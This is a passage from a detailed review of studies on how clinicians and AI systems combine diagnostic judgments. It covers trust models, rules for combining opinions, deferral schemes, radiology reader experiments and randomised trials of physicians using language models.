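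GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%, and workers using it scored 85.1%. They corrected 51 of its errors but changed 89 of its correct answers to wrong ones. Llama alone scored 78.7%, and workers using it scored 79.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. They corrected 74 errors and changed 66 correct answers to wrong ones. The two groups behaved similarly, but GPT-4o made fewer errors for workers to correct. Based on the reported accuracies, workers corrected roughly 38% of GPT-4o's errors and 33% of Llama's, and changed about 9% and 8% of the correct answers to wrong ones.

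The estimated trust was 0.285, so workers gave the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of the weight it should have had under the model. Some of this gap may reflect missing information rather than distrust. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by the AI's accuracy over as many as 50 attempts at each question, while a worker saw only one response. They also simulated a rule that chose between the two answers using the worker's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and raised team accuracy to 87.7%, still below that of GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, who could read the AI's reasoning and judge whether it made sense.

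The other estimates are less certain. Two methods put awareness at about 0.3 and 1, so the data barely constrain it. The methods also disagreed about which AI overlapped more with the workers. Kong and colleagues prefer the more direct method, which puts the overlap at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. The model allows two answer options, but the questions had four, and its formula predicts an accuracy of 84% for GPT-4o alone, compared with the actual 88.4%. The participants were also not clinicians, whose training may overlap more with a medical AI's evidence.

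### Why no fixed rule for combining opinions is safe

A hospital might hope to avoid human misjudgment by combining the two opinions with a formula, such as averaging the clinician's and the AI's probabilities. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that no such formula is safe in every setting. They assume that:

- the question has two possible answers, and the aim is to get as many cases right as possible;
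- each party gives a calibrated probability, meaning that of all the patients to whom it assigns a 40% chance of disease, 40% have the disease;
- a fixed rule turns those probabilities into an answer, without chance and without any other information;
- whoever chooses the rule does not know how the two parties' opinions and errors go together.

They call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the worse of the two parties, whatever the setting. That is a much lower bar than complementarity. The theorem is that every reliable rule always follows the same party, except possibly when the other is completely certain. (It may also break an exact 50–50 tie either way, provided that it always does so in the same direction.)

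The 34 invented patients below, built by the method that Peng and colleagues use in their proof, show how averaging can fail.

| Patients | True state | Clinician's probability of disease | AI's probability of disease | Average |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | Healthy | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| 2 | Diseased | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| 12 | Diseased | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | Diseased | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| 12 | Healthy | 20% | 0% | 10% |
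| 2 | Healthy | 0% | 60% | 30% |

The clinician and the AI are both calibrated. If each diagnoses disease whenever it puts the probability above 50%, each is wrong about five patients. Averaging their probabilities and applying the same threshold gives six errors. These are the three healthy patients in the top row and the three diseased patients to whom one party gives 20% and the other 60%. Following whichever party is more confident gives the same six errors.

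A calibrated probability can stop being calibrated once the other party's opinion is known. Of the 15 patients to whom the AI gives an 80% probability of disease, 12 have it, but none of those to whom the clinician also gives 40% do. The exception is a calibrated party that gives 0% or 100%, which is never wrong, whatever probability the other gives. A rule that follows the clinician unless the AI is certain makes only three errors here. Peng and colleagues suggest this division of labour, in which one party decides and the other overrides only obvious mistakes. However, the guarantee that a certain party is right does not extend to a probability of 99%.

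The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that every collaborative rule fails under some conditions, but not how often this happens in hospitals. A clinician can also do things the rule cannot, such as looking at the scan again or asking the patient a question. The result also depends on how performance is measured. If the score is the squared error of the probabilities, averaging the two parties' probabilities never does worse than the worse party. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to more than two diagnoses.

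They identify two conditions under which combining opinions does work. The first is independence. Condorcet's jury theorem says that if each juror is more likely right than wrong and they err independently, a majority vote beats any single juror. Nobody can guarantee that a clinician and an AI examining the same scan will err independently. The second condition is having data on how both performed on the same past cases. With such data for the patients in the table, one could derive a rule that estimates of 40% from the clinician and 80% from the AI mean the patient is healthy.

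### Giving each case to one party

Past results can also be used to assign each decision to either the AI or a human, so that no one has to weigh one opinion against the other. In this method, called learning to defer, a separate program called a router learns from those results when to accept the AI's answer and when to pass the case to a human. Suppose that the AI is right in 95% of routine cases and 70% of unusual ones, while clinicians are right in 80% and 85%. If the two kinds of case are equally common, the AI and the clinicians each score 82.5% alone. A router that accepted the AI's answer in every routine case and passed every unusual one to a clinician would achieve 90%.

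Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, tested combinations of radiologists and AI on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help in an earlier experiment. Most previous tests had used simulated human readers. The AI alone was right in 92.0% of its judgments, unaided radiologists in 91.9% and assisted radiologists in 92.3%. A router that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist reached 92.0%, no better than using the AI for everything. When the router could also choose a radiologist who sees the AI's output, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and the router passed 38% of the decisions to a human.

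That large gain comes from a small dataset and from the best of many versions of the router, although most of the other versions also beat all three baselines. No radiologist read every image, so Sun and colleagues merged the readings into one composite reader, which hides the differences between radiologists. The router also decided separately on each of 14 possible findings. It could accept the AI's judgment on an enlarged heart but ask a radiologist about a fracture in the same X-ray, and the radiologist would still have to open the image. A router given only the name of the finding did as well as any, so the benefit seems to come from differences between findings and not from recognising difficult images.

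*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Dutch breast-screening system in which the AI estimates both the probability of cancer and how uncertain that estimate is. When the uncertainty is low, the AI alone decides whether to recall the woman. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual. The researchers used half of 41,469 past examinations to set the thresholds and the other half to test the scheme. The AI decided 38% of examinations. Per 1,000 examinations, the scheme detected 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.6 women, against 6.7 and 23.9 for ordinary double reading. The AI's AUC was 0.96 on the examinations it decided and 0.87 on the rest, so its uncertainty estimate identified the cases where it was weaker. The scheme saved work without improving accuracy, which is useful for a programme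 that is short of radiologists.

*Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto, 2026) reports on a prospective study of 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain. The AI cleared low-risk mammograms by itself, and two radiologists with AI support read the others. In the Swedish MASAI trial, by contrast, a radiologist still read every mammogram. According to the Córdoba study's abstract, which the French Institut national du cancer (2026) reproduces, radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. Recalls rose by 14.8%, and the researchers could not show that the recall rate was non-inferior to that of standard reading.

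When AI clears mammograms without a radiologist, it cannot find extra cancers and may miss some that a radiologist might have found. The additional detections must therefore have come from the examinations that radiologists read with AI support, and the headline result combines the effects of deferral and assistance.

### Time, fatigue, learning and cost

All of these calculations give every correct answer the same weight, whatever kind of patient it concerns. Suppose the reader in the earlier screening example, who found 40 of 50 cancers among 10,000 women and raised 398 false alarms, is an AI. A radiologist then reviews its output and brings the totals to 43 cancers and 548 false alarms. Plain accuracy falls from 95.9% to 94.5%, so by that measure adding the radiologist makes performance worse. A screening programme might still accept 150 more unnecessary recalls to find three more cancers.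 The identity can account for this trade-off if researchers apply it separately to women with and without cancer.

The identity also leaves out the clinician's time. The team in the first example, which is 85.8% accurate, needs a clinician for all 1,000 cases, while a deferral scheme with the same accuracy might need one for 400. The hours saved could go to difficult cases or to patients who would otherwise wait, but they could also be spent checking the AI's false alarms. The Dutch researchers counted readings and did not measure how long they took.

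The rates *r* and *w* are averages, and they can change during a single shift. A tired radiologist with a long queue may accept an answer from the AI that they would have questioned in the morning. The rates can also change over months, as clinicians learn where the software tends to fail or get out of practice at reading scans without it. A router trained on last year's clinicians and software would then divide the work according to strengths they no longer have.

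Deferral also changes the mix of cases the human sees. If an AI removes two-thirds of mammograms and almost none of them contain cancer, the cancer rate in the remaining pile nearly triples. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare, so radiologists reading the smaller pile might catch more of the cancers and perhaps recall more healthy women. The Dutch simulation could not detect such a change because it reused old readings.

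## Experiments in which specialists read images with AI help

Calculations can set limits on how well a clinician and an AI perform together, but only experiments can show where within those limits they fall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone.

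### What the pooled results measure

The experiments covered tasks such as classifying images, predicting house prices and spotting fake hotel reviews, so their scores came in different units. Vaccaro and colleagues converted all 370 results to a common scale, Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), with a small correction for small samples. If unaided readers average 75% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and assisted readers average 78.2%, the 3.2-point difference gives a *g* of 0.64.

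That is the average Vaccaro and colleagues found when comparing human-AI combinations with humans alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). Compared with whichever was better alone, the human or the AI, the combinations averaged −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07), which would be a loss of a little over one point in the same example.

The −0.23 averages two opposite results. The combination beat both humans and AI when humans alone outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI alone outperformed the humans (*g* = −0.54). The positive result means that an AI tends to help even people who outperform it. The seven clinical studies in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* follow the same pattern.

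Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They point to two experiments with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time in both. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting every answer it gave. Since the AI was equally accurate in both tasks, the difference must lie in how people handled its advice. The explanation is plausible, but the pooled data do not test it.

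Medical diagnosis is a decision task, in which people choose among fixed options. Such tasks supplied about 85% of the results, and their average effect was −0.27 when the human-AI team was compared with the better of the two alone. In more than 95% of the systems a human made the final decision, as a clinician usually does. But the average is a poor forecast for any one hospital, because the participants included students and online workers as well as doctors, and the results varied far more than chance would explain.

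The experiments are also old for AI research, as they were published between January 2020 and June 2023. If AI systems have since overtaken people at more tasks, more tasks will now fall into the group where people working with AI did worse than the AI alone.

### Newer syntheses

A later meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues covers 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that, in this meta-analysis, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians working with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the case was handed from one to the other.

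Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, examined whether participants in the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis had any chance to learn. Participants typically had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, the average *g* for the human–AI team against the better of the human or AI alone was 0.12, compared with −0.17 without feedback, though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

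Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. The estimated *g* was −0.31 for explanations without feedback and 0.30 for explanations with feedback, although the second estimate was again uncertain. None of the experiments tested the effect of feedback by giving it to only some participants, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Berger and colleagues conclude that the literature underestimates what teams can achieve. That may be true of work where people soon learn the right answer. In cancer screening, however, a radiologist may not learn of a missed tumour for years, if ever, so an experiment without feedback resembles that work fairly closely.

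### The chest X-ray experiments

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 research system trained on 224,316 X-rays. From the image alone, it estimates the probability of each of several findings, such as an enlarged heart. The radiologists gave their own probabilities on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

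The radiologists worked with the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities added, with the patient's clinical history added, or with both. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Agarwal and colleagues used three designs because each has a different weakness:

| | Radiologists | Patients per radiologist | Readings with and without AI |
|---|---:|---:|---|
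| Design 1 | 159 | 60 | Different patients |
| Design 2 | 33 | 60 | Same patients, at least two weeks apart |
| Design 3 | 35 | 50 | Same patients, always without AI first |

The first design cannot show how a radiologist's view of a particular patient changes. The second can, but radiologists might remember the AI's earlier answer. The third rules that out, but cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of a second look. The main results were similar in all three.

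Carelessness or ignorance of the tool probably doesn't explain the results. Before starting, participants saw 50 example cases with the AI's output, read about its accuracy and had to pass a comprehension test. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. Their readings were about as accurate as those of the Stanford radiologists who originally reported the same X-rays.

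The reference standard was the average opinion of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, who saw the X-ray and the history. A finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates exceeded 50%. Because many chest findings have no definitive test, "accuracy" here means agreement with specialists. Agarwal and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they constructed the standard in several other ways, including dropping the cases on which the specialists were unsure.

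The two broad findings in the main analysis are an abnormally white area in the lungs and an abnormality of the heart or the centre of the chest. The AI's AUC of 0.85 was higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Combining the AI's probability with a radiologist's unaided estimate in a statistical formula raised the AUC to 0.88, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

Yet showing the radiologists the AI's predictions did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions did influence them, shrinking the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%. Clinical history did improve accuracy, reducing the average distance between a radiologist's probability and the correct answer by 4%. Readings took about 4% longer with the AI.

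### Evidence counted twice

The average effect was close to zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better when the AI gave a finding a very low probability and worse when it gave an intermediate one. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure but reduced the performance of those who had been confident that nothing was there.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The first is giving the AI too little weight. In their best-fitting model, radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88, where 1 is ideal for both. Kong and colleagues estimated that people answering quiz questions gave the AI a similar weight, 0.285.

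Giving the AI's output too little weight cannot by itself explain the losses, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction, but not far enough, still gains something from the AI. The second mistake, the double counting in Kong and colleagues' model, can do harm. Radiologists treated the AI's output as fresh evidence although they and the AI were looking at the same X-ray.

Suppose a finding is present in 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40%, and the AI gives 30%. If the AI is responding to something else, the radiologist has reason to go higher, because 30% is three times the usual rate. If it is responding to the same shadow, its lower figure is a reason for doubt. A radiologist who then treats the AI's figure as separate evidence, with a weight of 0.26, goes up to about 49% when they should probably have come down. In the experiment,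 radiologists likewise raised their own probability on average when the AI's was between 20% and 60%, while correct use of the evidence would have lowered it.

The model predicts that double counting would push radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those, the AI increased their error by 4.2 points on a 100-point scale. In another 25.1%, where the model predicts a benefit, the AI reduced their error by 9.5 points. In the remaining half, where the prediction is ambiguous, error rose by 3.2 points. Weighted by frequency, the gains and losses almost cancel out.

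This diagnosis is less secure than the finding that the AI did not help. Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister the model test, and they had to infer what each radiologist had noticed from the probabilities that radiologist gave without AI. They also tested one rival explanation, that radiologists fear liability and so report whichever is higher, their own probability or the AI's. It fails because radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent.

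Distrust does not seem to be the main reason the radiologists underweighted the AI. Only 16% said in a closing survey that they thought it inaccurate. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) likewise found that people under-respond to AI more because they overrate their own judgment than because they underrate the AI. If so, publishing better accuracy figures for the software will do little to change how clinicians use it.

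Agarwal and colleagues also calculated who should read each X-ray for white areas in the lungs. Even when they weighted missed findings very heavily, the best arrangement gave radiologists only 51% of cases, most of them without the AI's help. If radiologists used the evidence perfectly, far more cases would go to radiologists with AI help. Results from Sun and colleagues point the other way. Their router, apparently tested on the same 324 X-rays, gained most when it could send cases to a radiologist who saw the AI's output. That test was limited, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

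### Which radiologists benefit

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists across 15 findings. They measured error as the difference between a radiologist's probability and the specialists' on a 100-point scale. With AI, the largest decrease in a radiologist's error was 1.4 points and the largest increase was 1.3. Unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so these changes were large enough to alter a radiologist's rank among colleagues. When radiologists judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effects ranged from a 5.6-point decrease in error to an 8.9-point increase. On the two main findings, 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI.

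Some of this spread among radiologists is due to chance. After a correction for chance, the half who responded better to AI help gained 0.47 points on average, and the other half lost 0.36.

Years of experience, specialization in chest radiology and previous use of AI did not predict which radiologists belonged in which half. Unaided skill did not reliably predict the benefit of AI either. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and improvement on the same cases, the weakest readers appeared to gain the most, but the link was no longer significant when they used separate cases. Using the same cases for both can mislead because a radiologist who happens to do badly on them will probably do better next time, with or without AI.

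The AI's accuracy on a case mattered more. When its predicted probability was within 20 points of the correct value, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average, but when it was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by 16.8 points. Such large mistakes were rare (371 predictions, compared with about 176,000 in the most accurate group).

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed all 227 radiologists and found that skill does matter once calibration is taken into account. Calibration is how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches their accuracy. The less accurate radiologists gained more than equally well-calibrated colleagues, by about 0.7 percentage points for each standard deviation of skill, and the better calibrated gained about 0.5 points more than equally accurate colleagues. These associations are modest and would be of little use for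 deciding who should have the software. Neither is significant in a subset of 140 radiologists meant to match the one Yu and colleagues used. Yu and colleagues suggest measuring each radiologist's response directly, on cases that resemble the hospital's own patients.

Radiologists also differ at work in how often they accept AI results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) reports that among nearly 400 radiologists using software to find blood clots in the lungs, some rejected half of its positive results while others accepted almost all of them.

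### Six comparisons with the AI alone

Khosravi and Huo's *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) is mainly about choosing which cases to rerun without the human or without the AI, but they also looked for complementarity in six settings. Four come from the second and third chest X-ray designs. The other two come from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), a study with 116 participating clinicians.

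Khosravi and Huo scored every reading with a version of the Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts. If a clinician or an AI gives a probability *p*, and *y* is 1 when the disease is present and 0 when it is absent, the score is

1 − (*p* − *y*)².

For a patient who has melanoma, a stated probability of 90% scores 0.99, 60% scores 0.84 and 20% scores 0.36. Squaring the error penalizes a confident mistake much more than a hesitant one.

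The last column below shows what share of the gap between the unaided clinicians and the AI was closed by assistance, calculated from the two differences.

| Setting | Readings | Assisted minus unaided | Assisted minus AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| X-ray, design 2, no history | 1,980 | +0.006 | −0.018 | 24% |
| X-ray, design 2, with history | 1,977 | +0.002 | −0.014 | 14% |
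| X-ray, design 3, no history | 875 | +0.019 | −0.025 | 43% |
| X-ray, design 3, with history | 875 | +0.011 | −0.016 | 40% |
| Melanoma, AI | 1,508 | +0.084 | −0.021 | 80% |
| Melanoma, AI with explanations | 1,508 | +0.071 | −0.033 | 68% |

Over 8,723 readings, assisted clinicians scored above unaided clinicians and below the AI in all six settings. This is weaker evidence than six separate studies, because the settings come from only two experiments, each of which used one AI throughout. Within each X-ray design, the same radiologists also read the X-rays with and without clinical history. The gains in the two X-ray settings with clinical history are small enough that they could be due to chance. In design 3, part of the gain may come from reading the X-ray a second time.

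The melanoma clinicians gained far more than the radiologists and ended up much closer to the AI. Explanations did not improve their scores here, but in a later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations than with a plain AI. Balanced accuracy can improve when the Brier score does not. If explanations make clinicians more confident, they may get more diagnoses right but still lose points on the Brier score for the ones they get wrong.

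Assisted clinicians can outperform the AI in other settings. In one experiment, pathologists who read laryngeal biopsies with AI help beat the model on several measures. Khosravi and Huo themselves cite a programming test built for collaboration, in which people alone solved 19% of the tasks, the AI alone less than 1%, and the two together 31%. They also state that their clinical evidence comes from reader studies, not deployments. The table therefore cannot show whether a clinic would do better with the AI alone.

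### Wrong diagnoses or badly chosen probabilities

A clinician can lose points on the Brier score without getting any diagnosis wrong. Suppose an assisted radiologist and an AI both correctly identify the disease in every patient who has it, but the AI always gives the disease a probability of 95% and the radiologist always gives it 83%. Their scores are 0.998 and 0.971. This gap of 0.026 is larger than the shortfall in any of the four X-ray settings, even though both would have sent the same patients for treatment.

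The AI ranked patients better than 78% of the unaided radiologists did, as measured by AUC. AUC depends only on the order of a reader's probabilities, so a radiologist whose probabilities are all too low but in the right order does not score worse. Differences in calibration therefore can't fully explain the AI's advantage. After Agarwal and colleagues adjusted each radiologist's probabilities to match how often the finding was actually present, AI help still did not improve performance on average.

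But neither check compares assisted radiologists with the AI alone. In that comparison, the yes-or-no answers give a different picture from the Brier scores. In Sun and colleagues' data, assisted radiologists were right in 92.3% of judgments and the AI in 92.0%. Martin, counting any probability above 50% as a yes, found that assistance raised radiologists' accuracy from 90.1% to 90.6%. Because most of the 15 findings are uncommon, small differences in accuracy may hide larger differences in how often disease is missed. Even so, much of the shortfall in the X-ray settings could come from the probabilities radiologists gave. To measure how much, researchers would have to recalibrate the assisted radiologists' answers and compare them with the AI's again.

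There is no comparable check for melanoma. However, the seven clinical studies described earlier scored diagnoses as right or wrong, and four of their teams still did worse than the AI. Teams can therefore fall behind a stronger AI even when the measure is not the Brier score.

Badly chosen probabilities can also affect patients. The slider in the X-ray experiment showed phrases radiologists commonly use in reports, with "possible" covering 50% to 70% and "likely" 70% to 90%. Both count as a yes when researchers score the diagnosis, but a treating doctor might start antibiotics for a "likely" pneumonia and order another test for a "possible" one.

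## Trials of doctors and patients using language models

The radiologists in the experiments above saw the AI's output whether or not they asked for it. Someone using a chatbot has to decide what to type, read a long reply and pick out what matters. They can fail to ask for what they need, overlook or reject good advice, or accept bad advice, and a total score does not show which of these happened.

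### What the first trial ruled out

In late 2023, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians one hour to work through six cases. For each case, the physicians named up to three diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed next steps. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. After adjusting for differences between physicians and between cases, the 95% confidence interval for the difference was −4 to 8 points.

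That interval makes a benefit above 8 points unlikely, but one of 5 or 6 is still possible. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial that began the same month, gave 92 physicians five cases with open questions about how to manage the patient. Those with GPT-4 scored more than 6 points higher than those without, which is close to that range, so the two trials may not disagree.

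GPT-4's own lead is also uncertain. It scored 92% across 18 answers, three attempts at each of the six cases. Its adjusted lead over the physicians who worked without it was 16 points, with an interval from 2 to 30.

The trial did not test why access helped so little. Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting may be the reason, since they had refined their own prompt over several rounds while the physicians improvised theirs. All 22 physicians with surviving transcripts had used the model, so simple non-use does not explain the result. Inexperience might, since 29 of the 50 participants used such models less than once a month or had never used them. Regular users gained an estimated 5 points from access and the others gained nothing, but the interval for regular users ran from −7 to 16, so this difference is weak evidence that experience mattered.

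*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested 70 other physicians on the same six cases, using a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. A facilitator showed the physicians how to paste in the whole case. The AI then produced its own diagnoses, compared them with the physician's and commented on the disagreements. Physicians averaged 75% without the AI, 82% when it answered second and 85% when it answered first. The AI alone averaged 87%.

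These results fit the idea that the physicians in the first trial had trouble using the chatbot, though they do not prove it. The second group had more experience with such tools, and different graders marked their answers. The 75% is the average score for the first answers of the physicians who saw the AI second, so part of their 7-point gain may come from reconsidering the case.

### Advice that physicians saw and left out

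Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested a much stronger model in *First, do NOHARM*. They posted the paper in December 2025 and later added a randomised study from April 2026. The study's 100 cases are based on written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Each of 101 generalist physicians wrote management plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with a chat window to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including commercial AI products.

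Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, had rated a long list of possible actions for each case, from clearly harmful to clearly needed. Software compared each plan with those ratings and calculated

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of the plan's actions that were appropriate and *R* is the share of the appropriate actions that the plan included. Both shares give more weight to actions with more at stake, so that a potentially severe harm counts 24 times as much as a mild one. If 90% of a plan's recommendations are appropriate but it covers only half of what the patient needs, it scores 64%.

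Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources, but assisted physicians scored below the leading models alone. Physicians who messaged GPT-5.4 sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and sending more was not associated with a higher score. The transcripts cover 222 cases from 72 of the 101 physicians, so as many as 29 may never have messaged it. In these transcripts, GPT-5.4 made many appropriate recommendations that physicians then left out of their plans.

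Wu and colleagues calculated how the physicians would have scored if they had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans. The combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' actual plans and GPT-5.4's side of the conversations, so the physicians must have contributed useful actions that GPT-5.4 had not mentioned.

This calculation shows that the two parties' knowledge was complementary, but a clinic could not follow it as a rule. The combined plans include GPT-5.4's bad recommendations, which lower the score. However, omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors that AI systems made on these cases, so a longer plan tends to gain more than it loses. The experts rated only medical harm to the patient, not the cost of extra tests and visits. GPT-5.4's score also came from short conversations that the physicians steered, and it might have done better with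 a complete prompt.

Some of the omissions may reflect writing style. Many concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor may think too obvious to write down, and the scoring software often counted an implied action as missing. Although the instructions asked for a complete plan, this kind of scoring favours a chatbot that spells everything out over a doctor who writes brief notes.

### Whether the stronger party explains the result

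Three studies from 2026 report all the scores needed to check for complementarity, and their results conflict. *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a system for rare diseases with 23 physicians and 1,287 past cases, 371 of them rare. A rare case counted as a success only if every stage was handled correctly: noticing that the disease might be rare, making a first diagnosis, confirming it after tests, choosing treatment and predicting the outcome. The system alone succeeded in 21.3% of rare cases, physicians using it in 10.0% and unaided physicians in 0.8%.

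Requiring success at every stage magnifies the differences. If all five stages had the same success rate, these totals would correspond to about 73%, 63% and 38% per stage. The largest losses came early. Unaided physicians recognised 37% of the rare cases as possibly rare, compared with 57% for assisted physicians and 78% for the system.

In *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested OrthoPilot, which retrieves hospital records and medical literature before recommending a diagnosis or treatment. In one experiment, 81 orthopaedic physicians worked through the records of 307 patients without OrthoPilot, then again with it a month later. Every group of physicians improved with OrthoPilot, but none scored as high as OrthoPilot alone. The patients came from the Shanghai hospital whose records Li and colleagues had used to build OrthoPilot, which probably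 helped it match that hospital's decisions. The physicians always worked unaided first, so they may have remembered some cases the second time.

A second experiment avoided that problem by varying the order. Thirty physicians judged 1,870 complex cases with and without OrthoPilot, at least six weeks apart. They got 65.7% of admission diagnoses right without it and 77.8% with it. This confirms that OrthoPilot helps physicians diagnose more accurately, but only the first experiment compares the assisted physicians with OrthoPilot alone.

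In *HeartAgent* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the assisted clinicians did best. Two cardiologists agreed on diagnoses for 100 hospital notes, with and without help from a system built on an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. Even unassisted, they were more accurate than the system alone.

The AI was also far ahead in a kidney-disease trial. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 97 physicians, most of them kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult cases with or without suggestions from GPT-5. An answer counted as correct if the physician's top three diagnoses included the right one.

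| Study and group | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zhou and colleagues, two cardiologists | 65.0% | 59.7% | 77.3% |
| Li and colleagues, 25 or more years' experience | 65.4% | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| Li and colleagues, 10 to 24 years | 59.5% | 80.0% | 74.6% |
| Li and colleagues, 1 to 9 years | 56.2% | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 77.1% | 57.5% |
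| Chen and colleagues, all stages correct | 0.8% | 21.3% | 10.0% |

The studies use different scores, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. In every row, clinicians did better with the AI than without it, but they outperformed the AI alone only where they had started ahead of it. The same pattern appears in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. But the clinicians were ahead in only one row, which rests on a single pair of cardiologists, and a lead of 5 points on 100 notes could be chance. A better test would give the same AI to some people who do better than it and some who do worse, all on the same cases. The study by Li and colleagues comes closest, but even its most experienced group started almost 15 points behind the AI.

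*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) is a partial exception. It tested a system called PULSE on 82 published reports of difficult hormonal disorders. PULSE put the right diagnosis first in 57.3% of cases, compared with 23.4% for unaided residents. Three residents who had PULSE's output from the start scored between 48.8% and 62.2%, so at least one of them did better than PULSE alone. The highest scorer's margin was four cases, which may be luck.

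The difference in accuracy between the AI and the clinicians also does not explain how much of that gap the clinicians close when they use the AI. The Goh and Everett trials used the same six cases, and in both the AI started well ahead of physicians who scored about 75%. The physicians closed about a tenth of the gap in the Goh trial and about four-fifths of it in the Everett trial when the AI answered first. One obvious possible explanation is the way the physicians consulted the AI.

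### Who gives an opinion first

The trials give little support to the idea that doctors stay more independent if they form a view before seeing the AI's answer. Sánchez includes this idea in a proposed model of "calibrated reliance", but notes that the model is a conceptual framework and not an observed pattern.

Everett and colleagues randomly assigned sessions to have the AI go first or second. Overall scores were 3 points higher when the AI went first, a difference that could be due to chance (interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most directly affect a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher.

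One reason may be that the physician's answer influenced the AI when it went second. Its instructions were to analyse the case before considering the physician's answer, but it received both together. In a sample of 29 such cases, the list it was meant to produce independently contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI had not seen a physician's answer, its list contained all three of a physician's diagnoses in only 3% of cases. A second opinion that repeats the first adds little information and may make the physician more confident without good reason. A program could avoid this by generating the AI's answer before it receives the physician's.

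Huang and colleagues compared physicians who diagnosed each case before seeing PULSE's answer with others who had the answer while they worked. Accuracy was similar. Among junior specialists, it ranged from 47.6% to 56.1% for the five who answered first and from 45.1% to 59.8% for the three who had PULSE throughout. But the physicians who answered first agreed with PULSE more closely in the end. The correlation between their final diagnoses and PULSE's was 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 for all six physicians in the other group. Those six were correct more often than the first group on cases PULSE got wrong, but they also misdiagnosed more of the cases it got right.

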